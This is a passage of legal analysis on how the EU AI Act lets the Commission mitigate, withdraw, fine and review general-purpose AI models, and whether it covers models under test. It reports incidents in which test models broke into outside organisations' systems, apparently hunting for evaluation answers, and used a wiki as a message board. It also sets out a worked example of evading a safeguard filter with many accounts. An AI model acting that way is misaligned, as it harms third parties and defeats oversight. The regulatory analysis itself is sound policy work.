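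Some companies modify the published model and release their own version. Steptoe notes that a company becomes a provider itself if it changes a model enough, and that the heavier duties apply if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission could then send that company a separate request. A cloud company that only hosts the unmodified weights is probably not a provider, so Article 93 would not cover it.

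These limits also affect proportionality. Withdrawing a downloadable model would burden law-abiding companies most and dangerous users least, so the provider could argue persuasively that the measure was unsuitable for its aim. Nearly all the useful control over such models comes before the weights go online, but Chapter V does not require the provider to wait for approval before releasing them.

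### Older versions

A provider may offer a dozen versions of a model at once, and an order has to identify the ones it covers. If the Commission requested the withdrawal of only version 4.1, the provider could release version 4.2 the next day with the same weakness. The order could instead cover every version derived from the same weights that fails a specified test. The Commission would also need to know which versions are on sale. It declined to discuss this publicly in September 2026, according to a report by the German news site heise that Cornelißen relays.

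Withdrawing the newest version can also push customers back to an older one. This reduces risk if the older model is less capable, but increases it if that model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. The AI Office should therefore test the likely replacement before the Commission requests withdrawal.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so a compliance request under point (a) would be premature for most of these models. The Commission could argue that it need not wait to seek mitigation, which depends on a risk rather than a breach, but the Act doesn't settle the matter.

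### An invented case

Suppose the AI Office's evaluation confirms that a patient user can get the crucial step towards a biological weapon from the hypothetical provider's model. In a trial with a harmless task, 14 of 40 volunteers with the model produce a workable plan, compared with 4 of 40 with only a search engine.

To request mitigation, the Commission must show that this evaluation supports a serious and substantiated concern, that the risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities, and that the risk could affect the EU as a whole. The provider objects that a real attacker would still need a laboratory. The Commission replies that it does not have to prove an attack is likely, that the volunteers had no specialist training, and that the model is on sale in every EU country.

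In the structured dialogue, the provider offers to "substantially improve" its safeguards within six months. The AI Office asks for a measurable target and an earlier date. The provider refuses, so the Commission rejects the commitment. It gives the provider ten working days to comment on a draft request, then requests that the provider reduce a persistent user's chance of bypassing the safeguards to about 5 percent or less within four weeks. To justify this target, the Commission must show that it addresses the risk, that the provider can meet it and that a looser one would leave too much danger.

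The provider builds a filter that cuts the success rate per attempt from 3 percent to 0.5 percent and blocks any account after ten attempts. This appears to meet the target, because ten attempts give about a 5 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.05). But the evaluators open 20 accounts with different email addresses and make ten attempts from each. With 200 attempts, the chance rises to about 63 percent (1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63).

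The Commission now considers withdrawal, for which it has to show that the serious risk remains after mitigation and that no milder measure would remove it in time. The obvious alternative is to restrict the model to customers whose identity the provider has checked, which would stop one person from opening 20 accounts. The provider answers that it needs five months to build the checks and cannot tell which of its business customers pass on questions from the public, so the Commission can reasonably conclude that the restriction would come too late. It requests withdrawal until the checks are working, with a longer deadline for hospitals whose software does not accept free-form questions. This should satisfy even the strict reading of point (c), because the Commission has both an evaluation and a failed mitigation.

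The provider's best remaining objection is that people outside the EU can still use the model and people in the EU can reach it through a VPN. The Commission would answer that withdrawal makes access harder for most people in the EU, and that a measure doesn't have to be perfect to be suitable. The Commission's case would be stronger if the provider's usage data showed that many of the suspicious requests came from European accounts.

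The two comment periods, the four weeks for mitigation and the two weeks for retesting add up to ten weeks, not counting the structured dialogue or the time to draft the requests. Without an urgent provisional order, the model would stay on the market throughout.

### The Commission's statement about recall

The Commission publicly raised the possibility of a recall at a briefing on 11 September 2026, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had confirmed six days earlier that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On the day of the briefing, researchers also published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

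Spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to AFP, as quoted by Cornelißen, he added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" "in extreme cases and where necessary". Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026) presented the statement as a warning of possible bans.

Cornelißen considers the Commission's public mention of recall in connection with specific incidents new, but still thinks a recall is unlikely. Regnier described what the Act allows and did not announce a plan to use it. His answer suggests that the Commission regards market measures as a last resort. This fits the strict and middle readings of point (c) better than the literal one, although a spokesman's answer at a press briefing has no legal force.

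Stanciuc reports that by early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had received only requests for information. Without an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission could not yet request mitigation from either company under point (b). It could accept binding commitments from them. On the middle or literal reading, it could also request a restriction or withdrawal if it had enough other evidence.

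## Interim measures, fines and court review

The hypothetical withdrawal in the previous section took at least ten weeks, and customers could use the model throughout. The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out procedural rules for model evaluations and fines, lets the Commission order a provider to keep a model off the EU market before the Commission has formally opened a case. The AI Act has no express rule of this kind for models, so the first provider to receive an order will probably dispute the Commission's right to make one.

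### When the Commission can order interim measures

The European Commission can act under Article 5(3) if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, "safety requirements" or another public interest that the AI Act covers. It also needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act. The conditions differ a good deal from those for a mitigation request under Article 93:

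| | Interim measure | Mitigation request |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the Act | Apparent on a first look | Not necessary |
| Evaluation under Article 92 | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Danger | Urgent risk of serious damage | "Serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide systemic risk |
| Timing | Only before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine | Before or after |

Suppose a whistleblower sends the AI Office internal messages showing that a provider skipped its cyber risk tests, and customers are already using the model to write working attack code. The Commission could order an interim measure without waiting for its own evaluation, because the messages are evidence of a breach of Article 55 and the case is urgent when the misuse is already happening.

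The Commission can't use Article 5(3) against a provider that has broken no rule, however urgent the danger. For example, a provider might test a model carefully, release it in good faith and learn a month later that users have found a way to do serious harm with it. The Commission would probably argue that a provider who knows of the danger and leaves the model on the market breaches the duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks, but that duty applies only to models with systemic risk.

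The Commission's power to order interim measures also ends when it opens proceedings. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, called this limit arbitrary because investigations of complex models take a long time and the public could be exposed to harm meanwhile. The Commission kept the limit. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for an order and doesn't settle whether an existing order survives the opening of proceedings, so a cautious Commission would write an end date into it. If an emergency arose after proceedings opened, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

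Uuk also wanted the regulation to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on sale. The final text does not do so, but it probably doesn't need to, because it refers to preventing a model from "being made available on the market", and the Act's definition of making a model available includes continuing to supply it.

EU competition law gives the Commission a similar power, which it has rarely used. According to the law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force*, the last two occasions before 2026 were the Broadcom case in 2019 and the IMS Health case in 2001. In June 2026 the Commission used it against Meta, in a dispute over rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025, sent written objections in February and further objections in April, and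 issued the order on 9 June. The process took about six months, which is slow for an urgent measure.

Article 5(3) should allow the Commission to act faster than it can in competition cases. In those cases the Commission must show a risk of serious and irreparable harm, whereas Article 5(3) requires only a risk of serious damage. Article 5(3) also doesn't require the Commission to issue written objections before the order. But the Commission has used a similar power only a few times in 25 years, so it may not be quick to use this one.

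### Whether the Commission could create this power

Article 101(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts with "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An implementing act is a lower-ranking set of rules for applying a law. It cannot amend or supplement that law, as Verfassungsblog (2025) noted in a comment on the Code of Practice. If the AI Act gives the Commission no power to order interim measures against model providers, an implementing act can't create one.

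CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected to the draft, arguing that the AI Act and the EU's general product law grant such powers only for AI systems. It asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3). It added that an order against a model could affect many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

The wording of Article 101(6) supports the association. An order to stop selling a model is not a fine and is hard to call a procedural safeguard. The order also comes before the proceedings for which the Commission was supposed to write rules. The EU's two recent laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, contain interim measures in their own text, so the legislature knew how to grant this power. The implementing regulation's recitals explain the rules on access, hearings and limitation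 periods but never mention interim measures, so they don't help the Commission either.

The Commission's best reply is that Article 5(3) creates no new power. Article 93 already allows the Commission to request restriction, withdrawal or recall where "necessary and appropriate", and Article 94 applies the rule from general product law that an authority may skip the prior hearing in urgent cases. The odd phrase "safety requirements" seems to come from that rule. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission will use an existing power urgently, and adds conditions that protect the provider.

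The Commission could also rely on *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures, although the competition regulation of the time didn't mention them, because its decisions to end infringements might otherwise have come too late. The Commission could make the same argument about a dangerous model. Uuk made a related policy argument that interim measures fit the EU's precautionary principle and that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it.

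The strength of these replies depends on what the Commission orders. If it stops the supply of a model and cites Article 93 alongside Article 5(3), it has a reasonable case, at least on the middle or literal reading of Article 93 described in the previous section. The strict reading would leave even that order in doubt. The Commission has a much weaker case for ordering a provider to rebuild its filters, because Article 93 makes such a measure depend on an evaluation, and an implementing act can't remove that condition.

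CCIA Europe also objected that Article 5(3) gives the provider no right to be heard, and wanted to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk as an extra condition. The Commission added neither. The lack of a right to be heard in Article 5(3) may matter less than it seems, because Article 94 of the AI Act grants that right and an implementing regulation cannot take it away.

Citing Article 93 would also make the order easier to enforce, because the Act sets a fine for disobeying an Article 93 request but none for disobeying an order under Article 5(3) of a different regulation. A provider that ignored an order based solely on Article 5(3) might be fined only for the original breach.

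As of early December 2026, no interim order against a model provider is publicly known, and no court has ruled on the question. Little legal commentary has been published, and the two organisations that argued the question in most detail had opposite aims for the regulation.

### What the Commission can fine

Under Article 101, as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

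- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the AI Act;
- failed to answer a request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The Act doesn't list the "relevant provisions", but they surely include Articles 53 and 55. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that they also include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, appointing an EU representative and cooperating with the authorities. This reading makes sense, because otherwise a company could hide a model from the Commission without risking a fine for not reporting it.

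The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently", so a bad result alone is not enough. For example, two providers might release equally dangerous models that both turn out to help with cyberattacks. If one ran the best available tests, gave the testers enough time and recorded its doubts, while the other ran a single quick test and ignored an engineer who objected, the Commission could probably fine only the second. To show negligence, it would need evidence of what the provider knew and what a competent developer would have done at the time, which is one reason to ask for internal messages and abandoned test results.

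A provider can breach the information rules more easily. If the Commission asks for every test and the provider leaves out one it knows about, the omission is at least negligent. The Commission doesn't have to show that the missing test would have changed anything.

### The size of the fine

The cap on a fine depends on the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For a turnover of T:

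maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with an annual turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for larger companies. The €15 million cap weighs more heavily on smaller companies, and equals half a year's sales for a start-up with a turnover of €30 million. If the hypothetical provider with the biology problem has a turnover of €20 billion, the Commission can fine it up to €600 million (0.03 × €20 billion).

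The same maximum fine applies to all four kinds of conduct, so a provider that hides a bad test result can be fined as much as one that neglected the risk. Lawfare describes a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer information requests or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

It is unclear which year counts as "preceding" when calculating the cap. In competition law it is the year before the decision. If the invented provider's turnover was €8 billion in the year before the breach and €20 billion in the year before the decision, the cap could be €240 million or €600 million. The Act also does not say whether the provider's turnover includes that of the rest of its corporate group. Lawfare seems to assume that it does, since it puts the cap for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. It is also unclear from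 Article 101 whether a provider that broke several rules faces one cap or several.

When setting a fine within the cap, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account binding commitments under Article 93 and commitments in codes of practice. These could lower the fine of a signatory that kept most of its commitments, but might do little for one that ignored the relevant chapter of the Code. Article 101 gives no formula or starting percentage, so the first fine is hard to predict. In *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, Freshfields nevertheless expects more certainty for model providers than for companies under the national penalty systems for AI systems, because a single authority handles all the cases.

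### Periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for each day it continues to disobey. It is useful against a provider that is stalling because the total grows until the provider complies, whereas a single fine stays the same however long the provider delays.

The implementing regulation mentions periodic penalty payments several times in its rules on limitation periods, as if the Commission could impose them on model providers. Article 101 mentions them once, in the sentence on fixing the amount. As Uuk noted of the draft, neither text gives the grounds for imposing them, the procedure or a maximum. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act have express provisions on all three. The daily penalties in the 2026 amendments to the AI Act apply only to AI systems.

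The AI Act almost certainly gives the Commission no usable power to impose daily penalties on a model provider. EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and a passing mention in a sentence about amounts does not provide one. The references look like leftovers from another law or an earlier draft. Uuk recommended filling the gap in the implementing regulation, but this would have faced the same objection as interim measures, probably in a stronger form. The legislature would have to amend the Act itself to create the power.

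The Commission can still put repeated pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate. It could fine the company for ignoring a request, send a new request and fine it again. Each fine requires a separate decision, with preliminary findings and time for the company to reply.

### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission published its draft procedural rules in March 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported that it was drawing on precedents, and much of the procedure will be familiar to competition lawyers. To illustrate the procedure with the invented biology case, suppose the AI Office suspects that the provider negligently failed to test for repeated attempts and gave an incomplete answer to the first information request.

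The Commission first opens proceedings, a step for which its regulation sets no standard of proof. Opening a case doesn't mean that the provider has broken the law, but in a well-prepared case most of the investigation may already be over. The reported preparations against OpenAI and Anthropic concern this step, so a fine could still take a long time even if the Commission opens both cases.

If the evidence is sufficient, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. In the hypothetical case, these would list the missing tests and the incomplete answer, and explain why the Commission considers both negligent. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).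 CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

The provider's reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 words of English. Annexes don't count if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so the provider can attach test logs but can't continue its legal argument there. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex technical cases, but the final text has no waiver. The regulation also doesn't provide for an oral hearing. This may be a bigger handicap than the page limit, because the provider's engineers may never get to explain a disputed experiment in person.

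At this stage the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. What it sees depends on who is looking:

- The company itself receives the documents that the findings mention, without other people's business secrets.
- A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file without redactions, on terms that the Commission sets. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.
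- Nobody on the provider's side has a right to the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

This arrangement protects third parties whose information is in the file, such as a competitor that answered similar questions or a customer that complained. But it can make technical cases harder to defend. If the Commission argues that a competent developer would have tested for repeated attempts, its best evidence may be what rival developers did. The provider's own engineers could see at most a redacted version of that evidence, while an outside expert could read it all but might not know the provider's model well enough to explain why the comparison is unfair. Within a week of getting access, the outside experts can ask the Commission to release a further document to the company in redacted form, but the Commission will do so only if the document is indispensable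 to the defence.

CCIA Europe criticised the file rules because it worried that the Commission could disclose a company's source code or trade secrets to others. If the Commission disagrees with a claim of confidentiality, the owner has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the document. The final regulation kept the one-week deadline for objections, which is very short for an owner who has to check several thousand pages.

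After considering the reply, the Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case. It has no deadline. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must let that company comment before closing the case. Uuk supported this rule because such companies bear the costs of an unsafe model and have little leverage over its provider. CCIA Europe thought the decision should rest on the Commission's own evidence.

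The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective, as well as for the reasons already described for cases that ended with commitments. The draft allowed reopening "at any time", but the final text drops those words. The change seems to have little practical effect, because the list of reasons still begins with "including" and the regulation sets no separate deadline for reopening. The limitation period for fines still applies.

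The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish evaluation results, or even to announce that it has opened or closed a case. Uuk had recommended public summaries and a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence. Without these, outsiders may not learn why the Commission dropped a case or be able to point out what it missed.

### How long the Commission has

The five-year limitation period for a fine restarts when the Commission requests information, issues an invitation to a structured dialogue, requests access to a model or opens proceedings. The regulation's list of such steps is not exhaustive, because "any action" the Commission takes for its investigation also restarts the period. CCIA Europe wanted a closed list of steps that would only pause the period, which would have given the Commission far less time in a long case.

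When the five years begin depends on the type of breach. A provider with an inadequate risk assessment arguably remains in breach until it corrects the assessment or stops supplying the model, so the period may not begin for a long time. A misleading answer is easier to treat as a single act. If the invented provider sent its incomplete answer on 1 November 2026 and the Commission took no further step, the Commission could fine the provider for that answer only until around 1 November 2031.

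Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and each step towards collection restarts that period.

### Breaches before August 2026

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V and the chapter on penalties apply from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which began to apply a year later. It is less clear whether the Commission can now fine a provider for conduct between those dates.

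The Commission cannot fine providers for three of the four kinds of conduct during that year, because all three depend on formal requests, which it had no power to make then. For example, a provider that gave a vague answer in an informal talk in March 2026 can't be fined for answering a formal request badly. The question remains open only for the fourth kind, breaches of the duties themselves.

The official statements don't quite settle whether the Commission can fine providers for breaches that ended before 2 August 2026. In August 2025 the Commission said it could penalise providers that break the rules only from that date, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. This could mean that it had to wait a year to punish a breach, or that it can punish only later breaches. In its FAQ, the Commission promises to enforce "full compliance with all obligations"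 from August 2026, including through fines, but doesn't mention breaches that had already ended. The limitation rules neither exclude the first year nor expressly apply Article 101 to it.

The Commission can clearly fine a provider for a breach that continued after 2 August 2026. For example, a provider that released a model in October 2025 and still hasn't published its training summary is breaching the Act, and the Commission can fine it for the period since 2 August. The same applies to a provider that has never corrected a risk assessment that was inadequate in May 2026. The incidents of May and July 2026 involving OpenAI's models happened before the Commission could fine providers under the Act, but any failure in the safeguards or risk assessment that continued after 2 August would fall within its powers.

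A breach that ended before 2 August 2026 is probably safe from a fine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and the EU courts have applied the ban on retroactive penalties to competition fines. If a provider published its summary six months late, in April 2026, no fine under Article 101 applied during the delay. The Commission could answer that the duty was already binding and that providers had been able to read Article 101 since 2024. This is a reasonable argument about fair warning, but the legislature chose to delay the article's application by a year, and a court that allowed retroactive fines would have to explain what the delay meant.

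For the same reason, when the Commission sets the fine for a continuing breach, it would be wise to count the duration only from 2 August 2026. Signatories of the Code have an additional defence for the first year, because the Commission promised to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission would then find it hard to call the same shortcomings negligent later.

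### Review by the EU courts

Providers can challenge any Commission decision under the AI Act before the EU courts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. They normally start in the General Court, where they must file within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. They usually have to wait for a decision that changes their legal position, so they can't separately challenge the opening of proceedings or the preliminary findings. They can, however, challenge an interim order immediately and argue that Article 5(3) itself is unlawful.

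The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, which means they can reassess the amount themselves and cancel, reduce or increase the fine, though increases are rare in competition cases. For a withdrawal or an interim measure, they only check whether the decision is lawful. They can annul it but can't replace it with a restriction of their own, and they tend to allow the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions.

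Under the EU treaties, an appeal does not suspend the decision, so the provider must comply in the meantime unless a judge orders otherwise. The implementing regulation reflects this rule. It pauses the time limit for collecting a fine while a court has suspended payment, which would be pointless if every appeal suspended payment automatically. In competition cases, companies often give a bank guarantee instead of paying while the appeal is pending.

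To have a withdrawal suspended, the provider would need to show a plausible legal case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge would then weigh that harm against the public interest in keeping the model off the market. Lost sales alone are rarely enough, because money can usually make up for them later. A stronger argument would be that the provider's business customers would move to a competitor for good, or that the order would put a small company out of business. Providers have at least one encouraging precedent in the IMS Health case, where the General Court suspended the Commission's interim order. Houthoff thinks this is probably one reason the Commission didn't issue another for nearly two decades.

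The first provider to receive an order under Article 5(3) could plausibly argue that the Commission has no power to make it. The Commission would then have to persuade the judge that the danger was serious enough to keep the model off the market until the case was decided. This early ruling could matter more than the final judgment, because leading models stay current for only a few months and the full case could easily take two years.

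## Whether the powers reach models still being tested

Chapter V of the AI Act regulates models that companies supply in the EU. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were evaluating had broken into outside organisations' systems, and each company had been testing at least one unreleased model. The Act exempts testing before release, so lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on these incidents. The answer also affects what the Commission can do about models that a developer builds and keeps for itself.

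### The July incidents

During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) says the evidence suggests that the models were looking for the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity.

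One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. In the most serious, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic began trying to notify the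 three organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July, three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models were mostly doing their assigned task, but in the wrong place. This distinction may affect how the company fixes the problem, but it is a weak legal defence because, if the Act applies, a provider has to manage the risk from badly run tests as well as from badly behaved models.

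### What the companies told the Commission

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog. But a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, Parliament and the public learned of the breach from the blog, but the AI Office already knew.

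Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but the exact date is not public. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been active on the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI filed no formal report on that activity. It said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

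Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Even if Reuters is right, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

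It is also unclear whether the companies had to report incidents involving unreleased models. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty covers only models on the market, which leaves no clear channel for reporting an accident in an internal test. The Hugging Face breach happened to involve a released model, which may be why Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable but are less sure about future incidents.

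The voluntary Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines. According to The Next Web, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But companies can only report incidents they have noticed. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Anthropic found its April incident in July, after another company's accident prompted it to look.

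### The Commission's explanations of its authority

The Commission has given several explanations of its authority over the incidents. In September it told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model, including the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

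Two weeks later the Commission took a different position. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports it as saying that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) until its retirement. In October an official speaking anonymously in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gave a narrower account. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." By this account, the Act would become enforceable only if a model escaped and then affected the EU market.

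These positions are hard to reconcile. If testing a model can count as placing it on the market, the Commission has no legal reason to wait for the model to escape before acting. If the duties begin with pre-training, it is odd to promise not to enforce them during testing. The official may have been describing enforcement priorities rather than the limits of the law, but a company planning its next test would want to know which.

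In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit any EU-based organisations, according to Stanciuc. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson did not confirm this plan and said that the Commission had only sent requests for information. It had not announced any proceedings by 6 December.

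### What Article 2(8) exempts

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law still applies to these activities, so a company cannot, for example, use Article 2(8) as a defence under data protection rules.

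Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks this settles the matter. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during a test. The companies were evaluating their models internally, which is a typical example of testing.

Two other parts of the Act support his view on unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so OpenAI's prototype may not legally be a general-purpose AI model. A company also becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, and without a provider, nobody has the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

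There is also a reasonable policy argument for the exemption. Regulators want developers to look hard for dangerous abilities before release, and developers might run easier tests if they faced a fine whenever a difficult one went wrong. This argument supports exempting well-contained tests, but it is weaker when a company contained its test badly.

### Models that were already on sale

The exemption covers only activity "prior to" release, so it does not apply when a company tests a model that customers in the EU can already buy. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, relies on this point to argue that OpenAI had duties to secure GPT-5.6 Sol and to report serious incidents.

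The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company's later development of its own model as part of the original model's life. OpenAI could still argue that it was not testing the product it sells, because the models in the test were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks and ran without the public version's filters. But it would be strange if a provider could turn a regulated model into an unregulated one by switching off its safeguards.

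The dates could be a bigger problem for the Commission. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, says GPT-5.6 launched earlier in July, and *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* puts the intrusion in early July. The Commission would have to establish which came first, and whether the launch included the EU. The same question arises for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic does not date each incident or say whether the model involved was already on sale at the time.

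None of this brings an unreleased model within the Act. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has said the prototype was chiefly responsible for the breach, so OpenAI might argue that GPT-5.6 Sol contributed little. The Commission could test that claim by requesting logs of what each model did. It could also argue that a provider running a commercial model alongside a more dangerous one has to consider what the two might do together.

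### Effects outside the laboratory

For the prototype and Anthropic's internal model, the Commission's argument depends heavily on where the harm occurred. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

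The burglar comparison describes the danger well but fits the wording of Article 2(8) poorly. The exemption ends when a company supplies a model in the course of business, and affecting the market does not make a burglar a supplier. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation and that using it against unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". He compared the situation with the EU's product liability rules, which let a manufacturer argue in its defence that it lost control of the product unwillingly. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want to lose control, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent that. Examining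 the company's precautions seems more sensible for a dangerous research prototype, but the legislature would have to write that approach into the Act.

Treating an escape as a release would also have made OpenAI the prototype's provider on the day of the breach. The company would have owed technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data for a model that was not for sale. The Commission could choose to enforce only the duties on systemic risk, but a court might still doubt a reading that lets an accident trigger so many duties.

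If a model has already been released, the Commission does not need to treat the escape as a release. Effects in the EU would instead help the Commission show that the risk was serious and that a fine was proportionate. Such effects will be harder to show for Anthropic's incidents if the three organisations, which the company has not named, have no connection with Europe.

### Testing in real-world conditions

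Another argument relies on the exception for real-world testing, because the models acted on real systems. If the exception applies, Article 2(8) does not protect the companies, even for models they never released.

The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic intended to test their models in isolation, so their lawyers would say that this was a laboratory test that went wrong, not a real-world test. The Commission could answer that the actual events matter more than the companies' intentions. Otherwise, a company would lose the exemption by openly testing an agent on real websites but keep it by doing the same thing through carelessness.

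The point about incentives is fair, but accepting it would change little. The definition of real-world testing covers AI systems, and the Act's detailed rules on such testing are mostly for high-risk systems. Without the exemption, the Act can apply, but the Commission would still have to identify a duty that the company broke, and the duties in Chapter V fall on providers of models that are on the market. Once a model is released, the exemption has already ended, so the exception is unnecessary.

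### Risk assessment throughout a model's life

The risks covered by Article 55 include those from developing a model. A recital adds that providers should evaluate the model, particularly before its first release, and take measures throughout its life. The Commission's 2025 guidelines build on this wording by counting the model's life from the large pre-training run.

This argument works well against the provider of a released model. Suppose a company launches a model in January and is still testing its hacking ability in March. The company has to consider the danger that the March test creates, because development can continue after release. If it never checked whether the test environment was secure, the Commission could call that an inadequate risk assessment, even if the model sold to customers has excellent safeguards. This is close to the theory that Bloomberg's sources described.

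The Commission's powers can also extend to tests before release, at least indirectly. Suppose a company's model broke into a hospital's network during a test in November and went on sale in January. The provider could not leave the November accident out of its risk assessment, and the Commission could request the records once the model was on the market. The Commission would be enforcing the duty to assess the released model properly, so it would not have to claim that the Act governed the November test when it took place.

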